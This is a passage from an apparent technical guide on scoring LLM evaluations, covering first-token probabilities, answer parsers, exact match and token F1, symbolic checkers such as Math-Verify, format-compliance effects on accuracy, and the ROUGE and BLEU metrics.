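| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6 | 61.9 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9 | 97.0 | 68.9 | 69.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B would have begun its answer with something other than a letter on nine items in ten, yet comparing the letters' probabilities still gave the right answer on 63.1% of items. The letter probabilities can therefore be informative even when all of them are tiny. They can also be nearly useless, as with Gemma-2-9B, which scored 33.9% without prefilling and 72.1% with it. Prefilling moved it from last of the eight models to second, much as had happened with the older Gemma.

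Prefilling raised the average score of all eight models over 14 datasets, but Gemma-7B's score on a dataset of moral decisions fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. Prefilling also makes the model commit to an answer before it can reason, which is a serious drawback for models that normally work through a problem first.

With such models, the first token may have little to do with the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested Gemma4-31B-it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems without answer options. The model gave 0.995 of its probability to a single opening token. When the researchers forced it to start with one of its other likely opening tokens, its accuracy stayed almost the same.

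The failure also occurs outside ordinary multiple-choice tests. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on that passage. They asked it how many of a hundred readers who had only the note would answer correctly, and allowed only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. The quoted question ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. On three Qwen3 models, the most probable first token was nearly always a letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question before making a forecast.

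The scoring program compared only the five permitted numbers, so it returned a forecast however improbable those numbers were. In a test on 64 items, the median total probability of the five numbers was below two in a hundred million for each Qwen3 model. Guo and colleagues also checked, on 240 passages, whether the forecasts were higher when the reader had answered correctly. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC averaged 0.49 across the three models, and prefilling raised the average to 0.62.

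They recommend adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers' first tokens before trusting such a score. If the total is below one half, the evaluator should check what the model is about to write. A low total is only a warning. In another of their tests, the Qwen3 models judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. "True" and "False" had almost no probability as first tokens, but comparing their probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.86.

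Evaluators cannot use first-token scoring with many commercial models. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, reports that option probabilities were unavailable for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and some reasoning models. To score such models and open ones the same way, an evaluator has to read the generated text of both.

### How a parser finds the answer

A parser usually works through an ordered list of search patterns and stops at the first match. For a three-option dataset, the parser in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) first looks for a letter inside a LaTeX box, the markup that many models put around a final answer. Next it tries phrases such as "final answer is B", then a single letter on its own line, then a letter at the end of the text. For numerical answers, it takes the last number in the text if no other pattern matches.

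The parser only has to recover what the model chose. In one training example from Wang, Hu and colleagues, a model wrongly gives 40 as the least common multiple of 4 and 10 and picks option C. The parser should extract C. The answer is marked wrong later, when it is compared with the reference, 20.

Strict extraction accepts only the prescribed form, so it misses correct answers in any other form. Flexible extraction also tries looser patterns, which can match the wrong text. Suppose a question asks how much Ana pays, and the model writes, "Ana pays 12 euros, so she has 3 left." A parser that takes the last number returns 3 instead of 12.

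Whether to extract the first or the last matching answer depends on the model. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) takes the last boxed answer, because a model may revise an earlier one. For a pretrained model, the first answer is often safer, because the model may finish the problem and then generate a new question.

Parsers can work well on the kinds of replies they were designed for. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a hand check of 500 replies, in which the parser found an answer 98.7% of the time and had a false positive rate of 0.9%. Replies with several contradictory answers were the largest group of failures. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) notes that its loosest patterns could pick up a number that isn't the model's answer, but an item-by-item inspection found no such case.

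Answers are much harder to extract from chattier replies. On hand-labelled opinion replies that Wang, Ma and colleagues collected, string matching correctly identified the model's choice only 55% of the time, while a classifier they trained was right 99% of the time. It learned from the same models' replies, so it would probably do worse on a model with a different style.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared several answer-extraction methods with human readers, using eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Search patterns and option probabilities often made the models look weaker than they were. Using a language model as the extractor avoids some of these misses, but they found that such extractors also make systematic errors.

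Evaluators differ in how they treat replies in which the parser finds no answer. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on mathematics, records these replies separately but counts them as incorrect, while *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* leaves them out.

### Exact match, token F1 and normalisation

Exact match is the simplest way to compare the short answer returned by the parser with the reference. It gives 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. If the dataset stores several references, matching any of them is enough.

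Evaluators usually normalise both strings first, so that trivial differences don't count. A widely copied recipe comes from the scoring script for SQuAD, a 2016 reading-comprehension dataset. It puts everything in lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and reduces runs of spaces to one. "The Danube River." then matches "danube river", but "Danube" alone still scores 0.

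Token F1 gives partial credit for such answers. Here a token is simply a word left after normalisation, which may differ from the tokens a language model uses. If the answer has *a* words, the reference has *r*, and they share *c*, counting repeats, then precision is *c/a*, recall is *c/r*, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{c}{a} \cdot \frac{c}{r}}{\frac{c}{a} + \frac{c}{r}} = \frac{2c}{a + r}.$$

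When a question has several reference answers, the evaluator keeps the highest token F1. With articles ignored, the correct answer "Danube" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2 against the reference "the Danube River", so its F1 is 2/3. The answer "not the Danube River" contradicts the reference but gets a higher F1, 4/5, because it contains both reference words and adds only one.

Normalisation can also cause errors. Deleting punctuation turns "1.5" into "15" and "-5" into "5", so exact match would accept 15 where the reference is 1.5. Deleting articles turns "Vitamin A" into "vitamin" and the option letter "A" into an empty string. The SQuAD normalisation rules suit names and phrases from a passage, but they need to be changed for numbers and letters.

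Evaluators often use different matching rules for different types of answer. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* converts answers to lower case and strips spaces for multiple-choice datasets, but requires an exact string match for mathematics. Exact matching avoids confusing 1.5 with 15, but it rejects a correct number written in a different notation.

### One half, written three ways

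Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and the dataset stores "1/2". Three models reply "1/2", "0.5" and "The answer is 0.5." All three are right, but their scores depend on the parser and the comparison:

| Scoring rule | "1/2" | "0.5" | "The answer is 0.5." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the whole reply | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 after SQuAD normalisation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
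| Strict extraction, then exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict extraction, then comparison by value | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Last plain number, then comparison by value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flexible extraction, then comparison by value | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The strict parser here requires the words "The answer is". It extracts nothing from the first two replies, and the "0.5" it extracts from the third doesn't match the string "1/2". Comparing by value solves the mismatch but doesn't help with the first two replies, where there is no extracted answer to compare.

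The fifth rule matches digits with an optional decimal point. In "1/2", the last match is 2, so the reply that copies the reference exactly gets no credit. Only the last rule, whose parser also recognises fractions, accepts all three.

Token F1 gives no partial credit in this example. After normalisation, the reference is "12" and the replies are "12", "05" and "answer is 05", so each reply either matches the reference exactly or shares no tokens with it.

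### Symbolic comparison and Math-Verify

A symbolic checker converts both answers into mathematical objects and tests whether they are equal, so it can match $7\sqrt{2} + 14$ with $14 + 7\sqrt{2}$ and 1/2 with 0.5. The result still depends on extracting the answers and reading their notation correctly.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, is an example of how much can go wrong when a program reads an answer from generated text. Its mathematics test used the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH, with five solved examples in the prompt. A model had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A program then converted the answer with SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, and compared it with the reference answer.

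Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at every stage. The old program extracted nothing from a reply that concluded "So it's" followed by the fraction 1/9. It cut the equation $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$ to 0, and it treated "k = 1" and "1" as different answers. Math-Verify, the company's replacement, searches for answers more flexibly and reads sets, intervals and matrices. It also allows for rounding, so it accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which is sensible for most school problems but wrong if the question requires an exact value.

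Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. On average, they were credited with solving 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points, but scores for the Qwen family more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because those models usually boxed their answers and the old parser couldn't read them. The top 20 in mathematics changed completely, with Nvidia's AceMath models taking the lead. On the overall leaderboard, which combined several tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more.

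The old parser had particularly disadvantaged instruction-tuned models. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes asked about a large gap in mathematics scores between Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and its pretrained version. The leaderboard team replied that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, like those of Llama 3.1, didn't follow the format of the solved examples. A pretrained model tends to continue the pattern in its prompt, while an instruction-tuned one often answers in the style it learned in training. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard.

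Better checkers still make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such errors, cites tests in which at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct. However, the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% of correct answers in general science. A checker's settings also affect how many correct answers it accepts. When one audit rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

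Wrong answers are occasionally marked correct. The same audit found a configuration that accepted an answer off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, presumably because the relative error is tiny. That tolerance would be reasonable for a measurement, but not for a counting problem.

### Comparing pretrained and instruction-tuned models

These errors matter a great deal when an evaluator asks whether instruction tuning improved a model, because tuning also changes how the model writes. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained ("base") and instruction-tuned models, from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It used two common mathematics tests, GSM8K and Math-500; Math-Perturb Hard, which alters problems so that memorised solution patterns fail; and MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations.

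Munjal and colleagues reported pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 outputs is correct. Given only GSM8K's questions, the pretrained Llama3-70B scored 90.8% and the instruction-tuned version 58.2%. For Kimi-K2, the largest model, the scores were 98.9% and 67.6%. With eight solved examples, the gaps shrank to 3.9 and 2.1 points. On MedCalc without examples, the pretrained version scored higher in six of eight model pairs. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can leave a model dependent on examples.

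Their design makes that conclusion doubtful. For the pretrained models, they took 20 different first tokens and continued from each, which tends to produce 20 distinct attempts. For the instruction-tuned models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, where a model nearly always picks its most probable token. Those samples were probably nearly identical, so the pretrained models had many more distinct chances to solve each problem. Munjal and colleagues left a test using the same sampling method for both groups to future work.

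Answer extraction also differed. The instruction-tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format, and a program repaired malformed output. For the pretrained models, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, read each output and extracted the first final answer. On GSM8K without examples, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8%, well above the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2, but Kimi-K2 reached 95.8% with eight examples. It seems much more likely that Kimi-K2 had trouble with the output format than with school arithmetic.

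On Math-500, Munjal and colleagues scored the outputs with both a standard rule-based grader and Math-Verify. These are the pass@20 scores for four of the pairs, in percent, with the instruction-tuned model first and the pretrained one second:

| Model | Standard grader | Gap | Math-Verify | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.4 / 85.8 | -12.4 | 83.0 / 83.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.0 / 88.8 | -10.8 | 84.4 / 85.2 | -0.8 |
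| Llama3-3B | 67.2 / 29.0 | +38.2 | 64.2 / 33.6 | +30.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 94.2 / 93.8 | +0.4 | 88.6 / 89.0 | -0.4 |

The paper reports scoring discrepancies of up to 10.8%, which is the gap between the two Qwen3-14B models under the standard grader. Math-Verify reduces that gap to 0.8 points, and it reduces the Qwen3-8B gap from 12.4 points to zero. The two Kimi-K2 models swap places, but the lead under each grader is two problems out of 500. Instruction tuning clearly helped Llama3-3B under both graders.

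If a grader accepts 1% of wrong outputs and its errors are independent, a model with 20 wrong outputs has an 18% chance of credit under pass@20 ($1 - 0.99^{20}$). Varied outputs are also more likely to include a form that a strict grader accepts, whereas 20 near-copies repeat the same formatting failure. This may partly explain why the standard grader favoured the pretrained Qwen models.

The graders' scores differed even more on the 279 problems of Math-Perturb Hard. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B scored 39.8% with the standard grader and 68.1% with Math-Verify, while Kimi-K2 scored 76.3% and 64.9%. Kimi-K2 therefore led by more than 36 points with the standard grader but trailed by about 3 with Math-Verify.

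Math-Verify also makes grading errors, so its figures aren't the true scores either. Munjal and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct 1/4 because the model used a different LaTeX command for the fraction. The standard grader accepted it. In another case, both graders rejected the answer "C" because the reference put the letter in brackets.

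## Answer-format rules and whether breaking them is an error

Format compliance means giving an answer in the form that the prompt or the parser requires. If a scoring rule gives credit only for correct answers in that form, a wrong answer in the required form and a correct answer in another form both score 0. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model got the answer wrong, broke the format rule, or did both.

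In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) use a prompt that tells the model to pick the correct option and "Respond with only the letter", then asks which structure collects urine in the body: A. Bladder, B. Kidney, C. Ureter or D. Urethra. If a model replies, "The bladder collects urine, so the answer is A", it has chosen the right option but broken the format rule, so it's unclear whether it should get the point.

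### The case for 0 and the case for 1

Some evaluators would give 0, because they treat the format as part of the instruction:

1. An instruction-tuned model should do what the prompt asks.
2. This prompt asks for the correct option and for a reply of one letter.
3. A reply that does only one of those things hasn't done what the prompt asks.

Lim and Lim score this way. They call sticking to the prompt's format an essential ability in real use.

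Other evaluators would give 1, because they think the format is there for the parser's benefit:

1. The question tests knowledge of anatomy.
2. The evaluator added the one-letter rule so that a simple program could read the reply.
3. The reply leaves no doubt about which option the model chose.
4. The rule affected how the model wrote its answer, but not which answer it reached.

On this view, breaking the rule tells us nothing about the model's anatomy.

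The argument for scoring 0 depends on reading the request as all or nothing, which the prompt doesn't establish. Scoring 0 also gives a correct answer written as a sentence the same score as a wrong letter. The argument for scoring 1 fails when the reply is ambiguous or when the format is the task, as in "convert this table to JSON". Its fourth premise is empirical, and experiments with required JSON have found that it is sometimes false.

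The two sides mostly disagree about what the score should measure. The answer should score 1 if the evaluator reports the result as knowledge of anatomy, but 0 if it is reported as the share of prompts the model obeyed in full.

### Programs and people as readers

If a program stores each reply in a one-character database field, the sentence about the bladder doesn't fit, and the program either reports an error or keeps only the first letter, "T". A correct answer in the wrong form is then useless until somebody repairs it, so 0 is a fair score.

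But a program needs answers that are correct as well as in the right format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) compares small models that were only asked to use a format with the same models when a decoder enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Wrong answers in a valid format rose from 49.5% of outputs to 88.9%. The share of outputs that were both correct and usable hardly changed, because without enforcement the models had put many correct answers in malformed JSON. A program can detect a malformed reply and try again, but checking the format won't catch a wrong answer in valid JSON.

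A person who reads the sentence about the bladder learns the answer and may well prefer it to a bare "A", so a score of 0 is hard to defend for this reader. People do care about some format rules, though. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a test in which a response in the wrong language scores 0 regardless of how many other instructions it follows. That seems right if the reader doesn't know the language. Whether breaking the rule causes the reader a problem therefore matters more than whether the reader is a program or a person.

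### The same questions with letters, digits and Roman numerals

Lim and Lim measured how much a strict format rule can affect a score. They gave 20 instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the MMLU questions with options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV. The prompt named the permitted labels each time, and a reply counted only if it exactly matched the correct label. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

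| Model | Letters | Digits | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.03 | 64.37 | 0.00 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.00 | 63.56 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.48 | 80.60 | 8.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.35 | 70.80 | 67.94 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.12 | 72.28 | 71.55 |
| Average of all 20 | 42.16 | 63.06 | 32.62 |

The Phi models clearly had the knowledge, since they answered about 64% of the same questions correctly with digits. Guessing with permitted labels would give about 25%. Five models scored below that with letters and ten with Roman numerals, but none with digits. The rule also changes which model looks better: Qwen2.5 7B leads Llama 3.1 70B by 23 points with letters and trails it by 10 with digits. (Lim and Lim tested the 70-billion-parameter models on only 5% of the questions, but gaps this large are unlikely to be sampling noise.)

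They also counted how often the models gave any permitted label on MMLU-Pro. The average was 51.22% with letters and 98.81% with digits. For each of the six models that gave a permitted letter at least 88% of the time, accuracy with letters and accuracy with digits differed by less than 4 points. So most of the accuracy gap between letters and digits probably comes from how often the models gave a permitted label.

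Phi-3 14B's reported MMLU-Pro accuracy with letters, 30.45%, looks like a misprint. By the separate count, the model almost never gave a permitted letter, and the reported average for letters, 22.33%, fits only if its accuracy is close to zero. The MMLU averages in the table above match the individual scores.

Lim and Lim attribute the gaps to "implicit formatting priors", a learned bias towards numerical output. This fits some models well. When told to use letters on MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 3B gave a permitted letter only 7% of the time, but a letter or a digit 97% of the time. It doesn't explain the Phi models, which gave almost no permitted letters or digits when told to use letters. These models may have added the option's text, as in "A. Bladder", which exact match would reject, but the paper prints no sample replies that would settle this.

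The paper is also inconsistent about the source of the bias, attributing it to instruction tuning in one passage and to pretraining in others. Lim and Lim compared five of the models with their pretrained versions, with and without solved examples. Instruction tuning narrowed the spread between label types in only 5 of the 10 comparisons. This suggests that some of the sensitivity existed before tuning, but five models are too few to conclude much more.

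Another experiment removed the text of the options and left only the labels, so that knowledge couldn't help. A model that obeyed the prompt and picked any label should have scored about 25% on MMLU. The average score was 23.34% when the labels were digits but 13.90% when they were letters. This isolates compliance quite well, but a model that pointed out the missing options would also have scored 0, even though many people would call that the best reply.

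Lim and Lim tested only open models, which they compressed to four bits per parameter to save memory, so the exact figures may not carry over to the uncompressed versions or to commercial models. Adding three solved examples to the prompt did not significantly improve accuracy for any label type.

### Learning the format before the task

Strict scoring can also exaggerate what a model gains from training on a task. *Revisiting Instruction Fine-tuned Model Evaluation to Guide Industrial Applications* (Faysse, Viaud and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of this. It compared 7-billion-parameter models that had been through general instruction tuning with versions whose training also included 1,000 examples of the target task. The tasks included entailment, question answering and sentiment classification.

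After the extra training, ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with the reference, rose by 513.9%. Scores given by human graders rose by 12.0%, and those given by GPT-4 rose by 2.1%.

Learning the expected answer format can raise a model's score even if its classification of the text stays the same. Suppose the reference answer is "positive" and the model first outputs "The review expresses a positive opinion." One of its six words matches, so its token F1, without dropping articles, is 2/7, or about 0.29. If the model learns to output only "positive", its F1 rises by 250%, to 1.

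Faysse and colleagues then varied the number of target-task examples. Exact match jumped first, while the human and GPT-4 scores stayed flat or fell slightly, rising only once the models had mastered the format. Exact match could rise even when the added examples had random labels, since such examples can teach a model the answer format but not which answers are right.

This matters especially for held-out tasks, because a model usually hasn't practised their answer format. A strict comparison with the reference will tend to understate what the model can do on these tasks and overstate how much it would gain from training on them. GPT-4's scores may have the opposite problem, since they rose much less than the human scores.

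### Strict and loose scoring in IFEval

Some tests measure only compliance. The best known is IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more instructions that a program can check, drawn from 25 types, such as "write 450 to 500 words", "use no commas" or "wrap the entire output in JSON". The program doesn't check whether the content is true or good, so an essay full of errors passes if it has the right number of words.

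Under strict scoring, the reply must pass the check exactly as the model wrote it. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the phrase in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text make the check fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, based on three edits:

- remove the markup for bold and italics
- delete the first line
- delete the last line

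Each edit can be on or off, which gives eight versions of the reply, including the original. The reply passes if any version does. If $T_1, \dots, T_8$ are the eight combinations of edits, *r* is the reply and *q* is the instruction, then

$$\text{loose}(r, q) = \max_{t = 1, \dots, 8} \text{strict}(T_t(r), q).$$

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a reply that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correct JSON. This reply fails the strict check but passes the loose one. Loose scoring can also pass replies that actually broke the rule. If the limit is 100 words and the model writes 105, deleting a ten-word first line brings the reply under the limit. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

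For the anatomy question, the loose rule would accept a bold "A" on the line below "Here is my answer:". It would still reject "The bladder collects urine, so the answer is A", because the edits can only remove whole lines and markup, not extract an answer from inside a sentence.

Scores also depend on whether accuracy is counted by prompt or by instruction. If a prompt contains three instructions and the model follows two, it scores 0 at prompt level, where every instruction must pass, and 2/3 at instruction level. GPT-4 scored 76.89% on the strictest measure (strict, prompt level) and 85.37% on the most lenient (loose, instruction level). PaLM 2 Small, a Google model, scored 43.07% and 59.11%, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 34 points to 26. "IFEval accuracy" can therefore mean any of four numbers. *Thinking Intervention* uses strict prompt-level accuracy in its main text,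 while *Jais 2* reports all four.

### Does requiring JSON lower accuracy?

A model answering a mathematics problem in JSON might have to fill in two fields, "reasoning" and "answer". The evaluator can request this format in the prompt or enforce it through constrained decoding. In constrained decoding, a program sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, so the model can generate only the remaining tokens.

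The current dispute began when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that format restrictions reduce reasoning ability, and that stricter ones generally do more damage. On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON often did no harm, and it sometimes helped, perhaps because it narrowed the range of possible answers. These are some of their results on GSM8K, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, JSON with set fields | JSON replies that failed to parse |
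|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors weren't the main cause of the losses. That holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo and for Llama 3 8B on a task that required joining the last letters of several words, where Llama's accuracy fell by about 38 points and only 0.15% of its replies failed to parse. But for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the parsing failure rate is almost as large as the loss in accuracy. If both figures come from the same runs, unreadable JSON rather than worse arithmetic could explain most of those two losses.

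The order of the fields explains some of the other losses. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so it answered without reasoning first. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, found a similar fault in Google's software for calling Gemini, which sorted the fields alphabetically and so put "answer" ahead of "reasoning". Castillo renamed "answer" to "solution", which sorts after "reasoning", and improved the prompts. With constrained decoding, Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 93.0% on GSM8K, compared with the 47.8% that Tam and colleagues had recorded.

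The harshest reply was *Say What You Mean* by Kurt, who works for .txt, a company that develops structured generation and so has an interest in the result. Kurt pointed out that the free-text and JSON prompts were very different. One JSON prompt never mentioned JSON or named the fields, and only told the model it must "use the tool". When Kurt reran Llama 3 8B with better prompts, JSON scored slightly higher on all three reasoning tasks. On the last-letter task it led by 77% to 73%, or about six of the 150 questions, so the rerun is better evidence that JSON did no harm than that it helped.

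Kurt also rescored one set of the original free-text replies. A strict search pattern gave 35%, the language model that Tam and colleagues had used to extract answers gave 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns gave 61%. Kurt wrote the flexible patterns after reading the replies that the strict one had missed, so they would probably do less well on new replies. Still, free text scored well partly because the extraction model accepted answers that the strict pattern missed.

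Some of the loss remained in Castillo's corrected tests. Asking for JSON in the prompt did as well as free text, but constrained decoding did worse in five of six comparisons. On a task about tracking objects as people swap them, constrained decoding scored 86.2%, against 97.2% for free text.

### What the 2026 tests found

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It ran ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems with four required formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). Correct answers counted even if the format was wrong, so that the scores would measure reasoning alone. Average accuracy across six open-weight models was 61.5% with free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy.

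This is evidence against the fourth premise of the argument for giving a score of 1. Asking for a specific format changed some of the answers, and a more tolerant parser can't recover an answer the model never reached. A possible reason is that 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-form ones, which may have left less room for reasoning.

Parser errors inflated the measured loss even in this careful design. Lee and colleagues first scored the mathematics answers with a program and measured an average loss from formatting of 10.1 points. They found that the program was missing correct answers inside the markup. When they used a language model as the grader instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points.

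Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored no lower on average when the prompt asked for a format. But when the decoder forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

Researchers still disagree about whether requesting a format in the prompt or enforcing it in the decoder does more harm. Lee and colleagues conclude that the request does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested three models on GSM8K, suggests that the decoder does. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between a 3.4-point loss and a 5.7-point gain. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different problems and mostly different models, so both findings may be correct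 for the problems and models tested.

The effect of asking Claude Haiku 4.5 for JSON varied with the details of the test. Lee and colleagues found that it did slightly better on mathematics when the prompt asked for JSON. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that JSON instructions lowered its score on the hardest problems in MATH from 88.7% to 52.5%. Those instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required many fields, and 49% of the replies hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, the score recovered to 84.0%. With a simple form that had one field for reasoning, Haiku did at least as well as in free text.

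GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% under the same long instructions, and running out of tokens doesn't explain the drop, because none of its replies hit the limit. GPT-4o scored 17.0% when the JSON had only an answer field, and 58.7% when it also had a field for reasoning.

Fan proposes that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so a model with capacity to spare loses nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to fit this explanation, scoring 88.7% with JSON and 89.3% without. But when Fan later repeated one of Sonnet's tests with the long JSON instructions, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%. Fan suspects that a change in Anthropic's service caused the drop, since Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable. That may be right, but the drop still weakens the evidence that strong models lose nothing. Fan also cites an analysis by other researchers that found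 no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The results are much more consistent for one remedy, letting the model reason before formatting its answer. Lee and colleagues had the open-weight models answer freely and then, in a second call, convert the answer to the required format. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Fan got a similar result within a single reply by telling the model to think first and then write the JSON, which recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. An evaluator who uses two calls can score the free answer for correctness and the converted one for compliance, but this uses roughly twice as many tokens.

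## Word-overlap scores: ROUGE and BLEU

Exact match works badly for translations, summaries and headlines, because two good answers rarely use the same words. Word-overlap scores give partial credit for the words an output shares with a reference answer. The two best known, ROUGE and BLEU, predate today's instruction-tuned models by about twenty years and were designed for longer texts than most held-out tasks require.

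### ROUGE-L and the longest common subsequence

ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that grading summaries by hand at the scale of a 2003 research contest would take over 3,000 hours, and proposed several scores that a program could compute instead. Wang and colleagues used one of them, ROUGE-L, for Super-NaturalInstructions.

ROUGE-L depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the reference *X* has *m* words and the output *Y* has *n*, then

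$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}.$$

*R* is recall, *P* is precision, and β sets the weight given to recall. With β = 1, the formula reduces to 2·LCS/(*m* + *n*), which is token F1 except that shared words count only if they come in the same order. The summarisation contests used a very large β, which leaves only recall. This was fairly safe because the summaries had set lengths, but it would be risky for a model with no length limit, since extra words never lower recall.

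A program can find the longest common subsequence (LCS) by working backwards from the ends of the two texts, as the sample code in Google Cloud's *Evaluate Summarization* does. If the last words match, it adds one to the count and removes both. If they don't, it tries removing the last word of each text separately and keeps the higher count.

Lin's example has the reference "police killed the gunman". The output "police kill the gunman" shares "police", "the" and "gunman" in order, so it scores 3/4. "The gunman kill police" reverses the meaning and scores 2/4. But "the gunman police killed" also scores 2/4, because the longest common subsequence can include "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

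As with token F1, the evaluator keeps the best score when an item has several references.

### BLEU and runs of up to four words

BLEU, developed at IBM, is a score for machine translation. Its central idea is that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*).

An n-gram is a run of *n* words. For each *n* from 1 to 4, BLEU measures the precision $p_n$, the share of the output's n-grams that occur in a reference. An n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in a single reference. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* illustrates this with the reference "the cat is on the mat" and the output "the the the cat mat". The reference contains "the" twice, so the third "the" in the output doesn't count and $p_1$ is 4/5.

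Precision alone would favour very short outputs. Recall is an awkward remedy when there are several references, because a good translation uses only one of the possible wordings. BLEU instead has a brevity penalty, BP, for outputs shorter than the reference. If *c* is the length of the output and *r* is the length of the reference closest to it in length, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & c < r. \end{cases}$$

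Suppose the output is "the cat is on a mat". Its precisions are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and there is no brevity penalty, so its BLEU score is their geometric mean, 0.54. If the output stops after "the cat is on", all four precisions are 1 and the brevity penalty is $e^{-0.5}$, so the score is 0.61. The unfinished sentence therefore scores higher than the complete sentence, which has only one wrong article.

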